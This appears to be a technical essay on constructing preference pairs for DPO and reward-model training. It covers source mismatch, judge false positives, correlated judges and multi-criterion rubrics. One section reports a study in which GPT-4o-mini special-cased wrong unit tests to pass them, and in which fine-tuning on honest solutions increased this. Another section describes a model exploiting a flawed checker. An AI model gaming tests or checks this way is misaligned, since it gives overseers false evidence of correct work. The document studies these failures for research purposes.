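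Mixing sources is harmless if the developer does it on both sides. If every draw comes from the same mixture of models or instructions, then $g^+ = g^-$ and the extra term vanishes. A phrase typical of one model then gains only to the extent that the judge prefers that model's responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this design by gathering ten candidates from mixed sources for each prompt. Mixing becomes a problem when a developer reserves one source for one side.

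### Why developers mix sources anyway

One reason to change the instruction is to increase yield. At a pass rate of 1%, the loop needs an average of 100 draws to get the desired response for each pair. If the new instruction raises the pass rate to 50%, it needs an average of two.

*Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, an early example, trains a judge on both sampled and hinted judgments. One hinted prompt labels the better answer as better and asks for a rationale, and the other does the same but labels the worse answer as better. The method's pseudocode runs both hinted prompts on every input, even when ordinary sampling has already found a contrast. Each input therefore gives up to four pairs from sampling and one from the hints. The model then trains on these judgments as responses to the prompt without the hint.

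| Judge | Text creation | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.6% | 63.4% | 61.7% |
| Trained on sampled pairs only | 61.3% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| Trained on sampled and hinted pairs | 72.4% | 85.0% | 70.1% |

The table gives each judge's accuracy in predicting human preferences. Adding hints improved accuracy a lot on text creation and maths, but the difference on code was not statistically significant. The hints brought back inputs that had dropped out, added a pair to each remaining input and changed the source of the responses, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered. A version trained only on hinted pairs would have helped to separate their effects, but *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* doesn't report one.

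The method sensibly draws both sides of a hinted pair from hinted prompts that differ only in which answer they favour. A habit that hints cause in general, such as arguing for one answer without weighing the other, should therefore appear on both sides and cancel. The difference between defending a true verdict and defending a false one remains. Some of that difference is useful to learn, but a rationale that the model wrote on instruction may not resemble its natural mistakes. The paper also reports that as the judge became more accurate, its rationales agreed less often with its own verdicts. The paper attributes this to supervision that covers only the verdict. Training on rationales written on instruction could also contribute, though the paper didn't test that.

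A pipeline could save compute by using a hint only for the side that ordinary sampling failed to supply. In the pool of 100 prompts from the previous section, with a cap of 8, ordinary sampling completes about 54 pairs. About 37 prompts lack a desired response, and about 9 lack an undesired one. If hints fill every gap, all 100 prompts yield a pair. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of hinted responses, whichever way the hint points, and in 20% of ordinary ones. Among pairs where only one response contains the phrase, it is in the desired response about 1.7 times as often as in the undesired one. That average is much lower than 6 to 1, but the ratio is still 6 to 1 on the hard prompts, where a hint supplied the desired response. A model that can recognise hard prompts may learn to use the phrase there.

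The other reason is that a stronger model can supply better chosen responses than the model in training would find by retrying. Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of the chosen response matters by training an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on about 41,600 prompts. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, drawn from several models. When the rejected response was always the worst, changing the chosen response from a low-ranked one to the best raised the model's score on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected response from the second-best to the worst, while keeping the best as the chosen response, raised the score only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

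They also varied the gap between the two responses while keeping the chosen responses identical, and the score moved by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they raised the chosen response's quality and kept the gap roughly constant, the score moved by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

These results are good evidence for improving the chosen responses, but they don't show that source marks are harmless. Pan and colleagues sorted responses by score, not by which model wrote them, so the same model could supply chosen responses for some prompts and rejected ones for others. An AI judge may also reward some of the same stylistic habits as the reward model. On GSM8K, where answers are either right or wrong, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best improved accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

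Another of their results helps explain when a mismatch is acceptable. If the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the model in training, a DPO step with small $\beta$ is nearly the same as a step of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiment, the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8% on AlpacaEval. DPO in this setting therefore mostly teaches the model to imitate the chosen source. That may be fine if the source is better in every respect that matters, but it's a poor way to teach one specific behaviour, because the model also picks up the rest of the source's style.

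### What models learn from mismatched pairs

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) compared the two designs more directly. They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with DPO on 60,000 prompts, using responses from the model itself, from Gemma-2-9B and from Mistral-7B. For same-source pairs, they drew five responses and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. For mixed pairs, they drew one response from Gemma and one from Mistral. The reward model picked the winner in one version, while the response from Gemma, the stronger model, was always the winner in the other.

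| Training pairs | Reward margin (×100) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Both responses from LLaMA-2 itself | 2.82 | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Both from Gemma | 1.70 | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| Both from Mistral | 2.13 | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks | 2.03 | 14.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always chosen | 1.02 | 13.3% | 6.7% |

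The margin is the average difference in reward-model score between the chosen and rejected responses. The last two columns are win rates on two chat benchmarks scored by an AI judge.

Pairs from the model itself did best by far, but they also had the largest reward margin, so their lead may not come from the shared source alone. A fairer test of source mismatch compares the pairs that the reward model picked from Gemma and Mistral with those written entirely by one of the two, because their reward margins are closer. The mixed pairs scored one to two points lower than the single-source pairs on AlpacaEval and between the two single-source sets on Arena-Hard. Mixing sources therefore seems to do little harm as long as a judge still chooses the preferred response.

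The last two rows use the same responses and differ only in the labels. The reward model chose Gemma's response in about 70% of pairs, so a habit found only in Gemma's responses would be on the chosen side about 70% of the time. When Gemma's response is always labelled as chosen, that rises to 100%. The Arena-Hard score fell from 10.6% to 6.7%, below the starting model's score. Such habits can't explain the whole drop, because labelling by source also reversed the reward model's labels on the roughly 30% of pairs where it had chosen Mistral's response.

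The trained model's output shows that it learned features that distinguish one source from the other. Huang and Goyal looked at which tokens became more frequent after training on pairs in which Gemma's response was always the chosen one. Five of the top ten were emoji tokens, and most of the others were formatting symbols such as asterisks for bold text. The same kinds of token were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

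In a second case, the chosen responses were human-written solutions to GSM8K arithmetic problems, and the rejected ones were LLaMA-2's own. After DPO on 6,725 such pairs, the model's accuracy on new problems fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits, and the model learned to write more digits without learning the arithmetic behind them. It often put them in repetitive sentences with nonsensical calculations.

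### Making the two responses more alike

If the two responses in a pair differ in fewer ways, the model has fewer irrelevant differences to learn. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tried to reduce these differences by editing. Their method, CLAIR, takes a response from the model in training as the rejected one and asks a stronger model to improve it with as few changes as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response. They trained Llama-3-8B and used GPT-4-turbo as the stronger model. Both have long been surpassed, but the experiment is still useful because it included a control, Stronger Preferred, in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch.

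Both datasets therefore have the same source mismatch but differ in how much the two responses share. The word overlap between the two responses was 43% in CLAIR pairs, 24% in the control, and 39% when both responses came from Llama. The table shows how accuracy changed after DPO on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. It gives the best of 18 checkpoints on two versions of the benchmark.

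| Training pairs | June version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Two Llama responses, GPT-4-turbo picks | +4.0 | +5.2 |
| Llama response and minimal edit (CLAIR) | +0.6 | +5.1 |
| Llama response and new GPT-4-turbo response | −5.0 | −3.1 |

The edited responses avoided the damage that the freshly written ones caused, although the same stronger model produced both. With DPO, though, editing did no better than sampling both responses from Llama. CLAIR's best-known result, a gain of 7.65 points on the June version, used a different loss, which separately raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Picking the best checkpoint by its benchmark score also makes all of these gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new questions.

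The mismatch formula explains why editing helps and where it stops helping. Text the editor leaves alone is on both sides of the pair, so it mostly cancels. Changes the editor makes habitually are always on the chosen side, whether or not they improve the response. In an example from the paper, a user asks about a table of restaurants. The revision corrects the number of Paris restaurants from two to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". After DPO on CLAIR pairs, the model's responses grew by about 970 characters on average, compared with about 340 after training on pairs of Llama responses. This suggests the model learned to elaborate as well as to correct.

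Huang and Goyal's alternative doesn't need an editor. It selects similar pairs from responses that the developer already has. Their metric, DCRM, divides a measure of the useful difference between two responses by a measure of the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{e + d + 1}.$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the reward-model scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $e$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $d$ is the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair scores well if the chosen response has a clearly higher reward than the rejected one and the two are otherwise close.

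Across 13 datasets, average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for reward margin alone. DCRM's correlation with improvement was 0.49 on Arena-Hard but only 0.20 on MT-Bench. This is moderate evidence at best, because there were so few datasets and all were built from the same prompts.

The selection experiments are more informative. When Huang and Goyal reselected pairs by DCRM from the same pool of Mistral responses, the AlpacaEval score rose from 15.5% to 17.4%. For LLaMA-2's own responses, the score hardly changed (22.36% to 22.41%), probably because those responses were already alike. For Gemma and Mistral pairs, it rose from 14.1% to 16.8%, but most of that gain came from having a larger pool of candidates, since selecting by reward margin alone from the same pool gave 16.2%.

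Similar responses make a useful pair only if they differ in quality. When Huang and Goyal dropped the reward margin from the metric and picked the most similar pairs of LLaMA-2 responses, the score was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full metric. A developer using a retry loop could select for both similarity and a difference in quality by drawing a few extra responses after the first contrast appears and choosing the most similar pair with opposite labels. This departs from the fair draws of the case-control result, because similarity then influences which responses enter the pair, but it removes some of the differences that merely accompany quality.

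### When the instruction disappears before training

A source can leave traces in its responses even when nothing is wrong with the model or the final answers. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. The only way to pass the wrong test was to special-case it, by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that particular input. They call this a hack.

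The experiment had three steps:

1. They generated solutions under a system prompt that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them. It did so 28% of the time.
2. They drew ten solutions per problem and kept one that wasn't a hack. An AI judge did the first screening, and a manual check caught two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these honest solutions, with the system prompt removed.

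On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than before training, even though every solution it had trained on was honest. Training on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place reduced hacking.

The effect probably came from the reasoning that preceded the code. Half of the reasoning traces in the training data mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. One trace includes the remark that the model "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations", though it then solves the problem properly. Once the system prompt is removed, fine-tuning reinforces this preoccupation with tests as the model's normal way of approaching a coding problem.

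Training on the same solutions without the system prompt also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It decreased hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, but every model hacked more after this training than after training with the system prompt kept. The post concludes that hidden statistical traces specific to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the solutions, can't be the whole explanation.

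The evidence comes from a single coding task and a multiple-choice variant. Nobody ran the obvious control of training on the code without the reasoning, so the role of the reasoning traces is inferred. The post adds that this mechanism is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack.

The study fine-tuned on single responses, so it had no rejected side to cancel the marks left by the system prompt. Contrastive pairs can do better or worse, depending on which responses were generated with the prompt. If a developer generates only one side with such a prompt, its marks all fall on that side. For example, if every chosen response came from a prompt that urges the model to be careful, the model would also learn whatever else that prompt does to its writing. If both sides come from the same prompt, the case-control result applies, and marks that are equally common in honest and hacked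 solutions cancel.

In the coding task, solutions that hack the tests probably mention passing them more often than honest solutions do. If so, same-source pairs should teach the model to mention passing the tests less, the opposite of what happened after fine-tuning on the honest solutions. Testing this would take little extra work, because the 28% of solutions that were hacks could be used as the rejected responses.

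## How retrying collects the judge's mistakes

A scorer trained on pairs from a single source learns what the judge accepts, including what the judge accepts by mistake. The number of mistakes that enter the data depends partly on the judge's accuracy and partly on how rarely the model produces the kind of response the retry loop is meant to collect.

### How often an accepted response is right

Let $\alpha$ be the true rate, meaning the probability that a single draw really is desired. Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the probability that it accepts a desired response, and $f$ its false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts an undesired one. A draw is desired and accepted with probability $\alpha s$, and undesired but accepted with probability $(1-\alpha)f$. These add up to the pass rate $p$, so

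$$P(\text{truly desired} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\alpha s}{\alpha s + (1-\alpha) f}.$$

Take a fairly good judge, with $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.02$:

| True rate $\alpha$ | Pass rate $p$ | Accepted responses that are truly desired | Rejected responses that are truly undesired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.941 | over 99.9% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.857 | 99.8% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.485 | 98% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 0.113 | 84% | 99% |
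| 0.01 | 0.029 | 32% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 0.020 | 0% | 100% |

At a true rate of 0.01, 10,000 draws contain 100 desired responses. The judge accepts 95 of them and 198 of the 9,900 undesired ones, so most accepted responses are wrong. Accurate screening tests for rare diseases have the same problem, since most positive results come from healthy people. As a rule of thumb, an accepted response is more likely right than wrong only if the judge's false-positive rate is below the true rate.

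In the last row, the model can never answer the prompt correctly, so the loop should find no pair. With this judge, it finds one 15% of the time when the cap is $N = 8$ and 92% of the time when the cap is $N = 128$, and the chosen response is always wrong.

Rare undesired responses have the same problem, as the last column shows, because the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good responses. If the model misbehaves once in a hundred draws, then in 10,000 draws the judge correctly flags 98 bad responses and wrongly flags 495 good ones. A developer who retries until the judge flags a failure will therefore mostly collect acceptable responses, and DPO will then lower their probability.

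When the judge wrongly accepts a response to a hard prompt, the other response in the pair is nearly always wrong too. Training on the pair therefore usually teaches the model to write bad responses that the judge accepts instead of bad responses that it rejects. It rarely teaches the model to prefer a bad response to a good one.

### Why the examples that took most retries are the least reliable

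For any one prompt, an example accepted after many draws is as reliable as one accepted early. When comparing examples from different prompts, however, the number of draws matters a great deal, because needing many draws suggests that the model rarely produces valid examples for that prompt.

Suppose the true rates in the earlier pool of 100 prompts are 0.01 for 40 prompts, 0.5 for 40 and 0.9 for 20, and the judge above labels the responses. About 3% of the responses it accepts on the first draw are wrong. The share rises to 21% for responses it first accepts on the fourth draw, and 57% for those it first accepts on the eighth.

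*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reported this effect in programming, with unit tests as the judge. On HumanEval+, a set of short coding problems with extra tests, false positives became more common as the number of attempts rose, because the easy problems drop out of the search within a few tries, leaving the hard ones. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this effect for preference pairs in mathematics, and their human checkers found the predicted rise in real data.

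Raising the cap therefore increases the share of wrong labels as well as the compute used. In the pool of 100 prompts, a cap of 8 gives about 62 pairs, of which 11% have a wrong chosen response. A cap of 128 gives 99 pairs, of which 28% do. The higher cap brings the hard prompts back into the dataset, but 21 of the 37 extra pairs have a wrong chosen response.

Rao and colleagues also tested this directly by replacing the reference answers of 20% of their maths problems with "0" and building pairs from Llama-3.1-8B's responses. The pipeline found a response matching the false answer 4.3% of the time with two responses per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If each response had a constant 2.2% chance of matching, the rates would be about 4.3% and 30%, so repetition alone is enough to explain the increase.

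The effect on the trained model was less clear. After four rounds of training on the corrupted data, accuracy was 19.1% with 16 responses per problem and 12.7% with two. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a shortage of usable pairs, since two responses gave 3,722 pairs and 16 gave 14,823. With clean answers and the dataset fixed at 5,000 pairs, accuracy was between 21.3% and 21.4% with 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses per problem. The evidence that more sampling collects more false labels is strong, but on these numbers more sampling may still help a developer who is short of pairs.

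All these calculations assume that the judge's false positives are spread evenly over prompts, which may not be true. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language-model judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of models weaker than the judge. The judge's false positives would then cluster on prompts with a tempting wrong answer.

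Suppose the judge accepts half of all wrong responses on 4% of the hard prompts and none on the rest, so it still accepts 2% of them on average. With a cap of 8, that 4% of prompts supplies 36% of the pairs from hard prompts, and nearly all of those pairs have a wrong chosen response. Overall, the chosen response is wrong in 35% of the pairs from hard prompts, compared with 68% when the judge's errors are spread evenly. But these mistakes turn up within the first few draws, so a developer who distrusts only the examples that took many retries would miss them.

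### Adding a second judge

One remedy is to keep a response as the desired example only if a second judge also accepts it. If the second judge has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, both accept a desired response with probability $0.95^2 \approx 0.90$ and an undesired one with probability $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. At a true rate of 0.01, the share of accepted responses that are actually desired rises from 32% to 96%. The loop also gets slower, averaging 106 draws per accepted response instead of 34. But if the second judge makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts everything the first accepted, and the share stays at 32%.

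Real judges fall in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave judges pairs of responses with trusted labels and measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21. For estimating an average error rate, $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5.

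Better judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adjusting for how hard each pair was for the open-weight judges hardly changed the result.

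In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but differences in how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall.

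The second-judge calculation can be repeated with these correlations. Two judges with error correlation $\rho$ both accept an undesired response with probability $f^2 + \rho f(1-f)$, and a desired one with probability $s^2 + \rho s(1-s)$. At a true rate of 0.01:

| Second judge's errors | Correlation $\rho$ | Accepted responses that are truly desired |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 96% |
| As among the ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 67% |
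| As among the nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 54% |
| As among the three frontier judges | 0.56 | 45% |
| Identical | 1 | 32% |

These figures are rough because the studies measured correlation in other tasks, among judges that erred more than 2% of the time. If the 7.7-fold ratio holds at a 2% error rate but the correlation doesn't, the figure for the three frontier judges is 75% instead of 45%. Either way, a second frontier judge helps much less than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

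Using a very different model doesn't solve this by itself. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, but the open-weight judges were right only about two-thirds of the time when comparing two responses directly. Even a fully independent second judge with that accuracy would raise the share from 32% to just 48%. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the specialised decision models it tested.

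### Pairing the highest score with the lowest

A retry loop keeps the same acceptance standard however many responses it draws. When a pipeline instead pairs the highest-scored of $n$ responses with the lowest-scored, the standard rises with $n$, which introduces a different error.

A response's score is its quality plus some error, so the response with the highest score out of many probably had an error in its favour, and the one with the lowest score probably had an error against it. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

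Suppose quality and the judge's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Then, on average, half of the top response's lead over the average score is error, whatever $n$ is. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best of 5 leads by about 1.6 on average, of which 0.8 is error. The best of 400 leads by about 4.2, of which 2.1 is error. The overestimate grows with $n$, but in this model the chosen response's real quality does too.

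That stops being true if the judge badly overrates a few responses. Suppose one response in 200 is poor but has a feature that adds five standard deviations to its score. Such a response will usually get the highest score in any batch that contains it. Only 2.5% of batches of 5 contain one, compared with 87% of batches of 400.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this for best-of-$n$ sampling, where a system shows the user the top-scored response. They prove, under some conditions on the distributions, that as $n$ grows the expected true reward either moves in one direction or reverses direction exactly once. They call the theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it also allows steady improvement. They also trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, whose scores they treated as the true reward, and selected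 from up to 12,600 responses per prompt. In some runs the true reward rose and then fell while the small model's score kept climbing. The chosen side of a best-against-worst pair is a best-of-$n$ sample, so the result applies to it directly.

#### Length and formatting

Some of a judge's errors come from features that are easy to produce. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave judges pairs of responses that differed in only one formatting feature. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, preferred bold text 98% of the time but was neutral about lists. In existing preference datasets, the preferred responses were also longer. In one collection labelled by GPT-4, they averaged 325 words, against 239 for the others. Human labellers showed a smaller gap, with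 averages of 192 and 160 words.

Selecting the highest-scored and lowest-scored responses amplifies this kind of bias. Suppose a feature has no effect on quality, appears in half of all responses, and adds one standard deviation to the score. With 5 responses per prompt, it will appear in 76% of the best responses and 24% of the worst. With 400, it will appear in 96% and 4%. If a retry loop instead accepts any response that scores above the median, the feature will appear in 69% of chosen responses, whatever the cap on retries. Pairing the best responses with the worst can therefore create something like a source mismatch, even though one model wrote them all.

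Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the best and worst of five of its own responses. Llama already used bold text and lists often, and it used both more after training. This happened even when the reward model's training data contained no examples of either, though that reward model still slightly favoured bold text. They didn't vary the number of responses, so how the effect grows with $n$ is a prediction from the arithmetic above.

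#### The decline as more responses are drawn

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a larger $n$ in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring and trained with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

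To find out why, they drew 200 responses per prompt and marked seven points in each prompt's scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations either side of it. Pairing each point with every lower one gave 21 datasets, and training four models on each gave 84 trained models. In most cases the best dataset had its chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and its rejected response two below. A smaller set of runs with 400 responses per prompt, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone, gave these win rates:

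| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Lowest | 42.0% |
| Highest | 2 SD below the mean | 49.1% |
| Highest | 1 SD below the mean | 48.3% |
| Highest | At the mean | 48.2% |
| Highest | 2 SD above the mean | 28.4% |
| 2 SD above the mean | 2 SD below the mean | 50.7% |
| 2 SD above the mean | Lowest | 39.4% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie near two standard deviations below the mean. The table supports a looser rule of avoiding the very lowest response. Rejecting an average response did almost as well as rejecting one two standard deviations below the mean, and a one-point gap is small on a benchmark of 805 questions. Their practical recipe uses the lowest of five random responses to approximate the two-standard-deviation point, but if scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2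 standard deviations below the mean.

The winner's curse doesn't explain this pattern well. If overrated chosen responses were the main problem, replacing the highest-scored response should have helped regardless of which response was rejected. But the replacement made results slightly worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scored one. Results also improved over most of the range as $n$ grew from 5 to 200, with the best of $n$ responses as chosen and the lowest of five always as rejected, so the reward model's top picks were apparently still getting better.

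Xiao and colleagues blame saturation and overfitting. They argue that extreme pairs are so easy to tell apart that the model soon has little left to learn from them. The highest-against-lowest pairs did have the lowest training loss, which is consistent with this. But their mathematical argument puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, which contains only the trained model's own log-probability ratios. Another possibility is that the lowest of several hundred responses is often broken in some obvious way, such as repeating itself, so the model learns nothing about ordinary faults from rejecting it. Reading a sample of those responses would help settle the question.

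#### Pairs with a small difference in score

Pairs that are too close in quality can do harm, as extreme pairs can. The 28.4% in the table comes from pairing the highest-scoring response with one that was nearly as good. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found the same when they sorted UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by the difference between the two responses' ratings. They used DPO to train one model on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups. The model trained on the largest differences did best, and the one trained on the smallest did worst.

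Pang and colleagues suggest keeping the close pairs but using them for ordinary fine-tuning instead of DPO. Their method applies DPO to the clear pairs, then fine-tunes the model on the chosen responses from the 7,387 closest pairs. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 20.4% to 16.6%. The results also depend on the cut-off between clear and close pairs. When they raised it from a rating difference of 0.5 to 1.0, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 6.5%.

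They attribute the trouble with close pairs to a known side effect of DPO, in which the probabilities of both responses fall. Labelling error could also explain it. When two ratings are close, a small error can reverse their order, so the label is only a little better than a coin toss. Fine-tuning on the chosen response depends less on that label, because the response only has to be good, not better than the other one.

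If a retry loop produces one response just above the judge's threshold and another just below it, the two get opposite labels, and the stored pair looks the same as one with a clear difference. A developer whose judge produces a score should therefore store the score along with the label.

### Mistakes that the training record cannot show

Long waits suggest low true rates, but a developer can't find the judge's mistakes from the loop's logs alone. In the table at the start of this section, a true rate of 0.01 gives a pass rate of 2.9%, and two-thirds of the accepted responses are wrong. A perfect judge and a model that is right 2.9% of the time would produce the same counts with no wrong labels. A developer can use the number of retries to decide which examples to suspect only if they already know that the judge makes false positives.

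*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a general form of this for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The training record includes every prompt, response, label and gradient. None of these depends on which accepted responses are really correct, so the record looks the same whether or not the checker is perfect. Therefore, no monitor using only the record can detect the errors, and no adjustment based on it can guarantee fewer errors without risking the loss of correct responses. The proofs assume that the checker never rejects a correct response. The argument about detection also applies to preference pairs, because the only labels in a retry loop's logs are the judge's own.

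Their experiment shows how misleading the record can be. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the responses were correct. They designed the task to make cheating easy, so these figures aren't typical of real checkers.

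When Moya and colleagues added a correction based on the true labels of accepted responses, 97.2% of the responses were correct. Checking a random quarter of the accepted responses was enough to reach 95.2%.

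## Rubrics with several criteria

So far, each response has had a single label, desired or undesired. A rubric is a list of separately judged criteria, so a response can meet some and miss others. To teach one criterion, a developer needs a chosen response that meets it and a rejected response that doesn't, and the two should otherwise be as similar as possible. A loop that stops once it has one overall pass and one overall failure often returns a pair that doesn't meet these conditions.

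### Five criteria, each met 80% of the time

Suppose a rubric for answers to medical questions has five criteria: an answer should be accurate, mention when to see a doctor, suit the patient's age, be brief and avoid jargon. The model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others. A response then passes all five with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. It fails only the criterion about seeing a doctor with probability

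$$0.2 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.08,$$

so finding such a response takes about 12 draws on average.

A loop that accepts any failure as the rejected response needs 3.5 draws per pair on average, compared with 12.8 for a loop that waits for a full pass and a response that fails only the doctor criterion. With a cap of 8 draws, the first loop has a yield of 96% and the second 47%.

The faster loop returns messier rejected responses. The average response fails $5 \times 0.2 = 1$ criterion, but that average includes the third of responses that fail none. Among the rest,

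$$\mathbb{E}[\text{criteria failed} \mid \text{at least one failed}] = \frac{1}{1-0.8^5} \approx 1.5.$$

About 39% of the rejected responses fail two or more criteria, and only 12% fail the doctor criterion and nothing else. If a rejected response is full of jargon and also omits when to see a doctor, the pair can't show which fault mattered, a problem statisticians call confounding. With independent failures and enough pairs, a scorer can still separate the two, because each fault sometimes occurs alone. This gets harder as the rubric grows:

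| Number of criteria | Responses that pass all | Draws to find a response failing only one named criterion | Criteria failed per rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 51% | 8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 33% | 12 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11% | 37 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1% | 347 | 4.0 |

Long rubrics are common. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most examples in existing rubric datasets have at least seven criteria.

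Unequal pass rates cause a different problem. Suppose the model mentions when to see a doctor 99% of the time and meets each of the other four criteria 80% of the time. A response that fails only the doctor criterion now takes about 244 draws. In a loop that accepts any failure, 1.7% of rejected responses omit the advice, while each of the other faults appears in 34%. The pairs then teach the model a lot about jargon and almost nothing about mentioning when to see a doctor, even though the yield looks excellent.

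If the judge has the error rates from the previous section on each criterion, and all five pass rates are again 80%, about one in six responses labelled as failing only the doctor criterion would actually meet it.

### When failures come together

A rubric's criteria are rarely independent. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts by AI agents on five criteria meant to capture distinct qualities. Correlations between the criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. The paper infers that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities, although each criterion still added some information about whether to accept an attempt.

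A correlation of 0.60 can arise, for example, if a shared cause such as carelessness determines whether all five criteria pass or fail together in 60% of responses, and the criteria are independent in the other 40%. Each pass rate is still 80%, but the average rejected response now fails 2.6 criteria, and a response that fails only the doctor criterion takes about 31 draws. When the advice about doctors is missing, jargon is present 68% of the time, compared with 20% under independence. A model trained on these pairs could lower its loss by cutting the jargon and still leave out the advice. Other patterns of correlation would give different figures.

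In the extreme case, two criteria restate the same requirement. No response can then fail just one of them, so resampling until the judge reports such a failure will yield only the judge's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) addresses a related problem in reinforcement learning, where it ignores some criteria at random to reduce overfitting. If three criteria repeat a requirement and each is dropped independently 30% of the time, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit. A developer building pairs could merge such criteria before sampling.

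Merging may do little harm. In *CDRRM*, Liu and colleagues removed one to three criteria at random from each training example and retrained their reward model. Its accuracy, 95.65% with the full rubrics, changed by at most 0.42 percentage points.

### Finding pairs that differ on one criterion

Keeping every draw reduces the number needed. In the independent example, it takes about 28 draws on average to find a full pass and, for each of the five criteria, a response that fails only that one. Five separate searches would take more than twice as many.

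The chosen response doesn't have to pass every criterion either. If two responses are both full of jargon and differ only in their advice about doctors, the pair still isolates that advice, because both responses share the jargon. A batch of eight responses contains on average about two pairs that differ on the doctor criterion and match on the other four.

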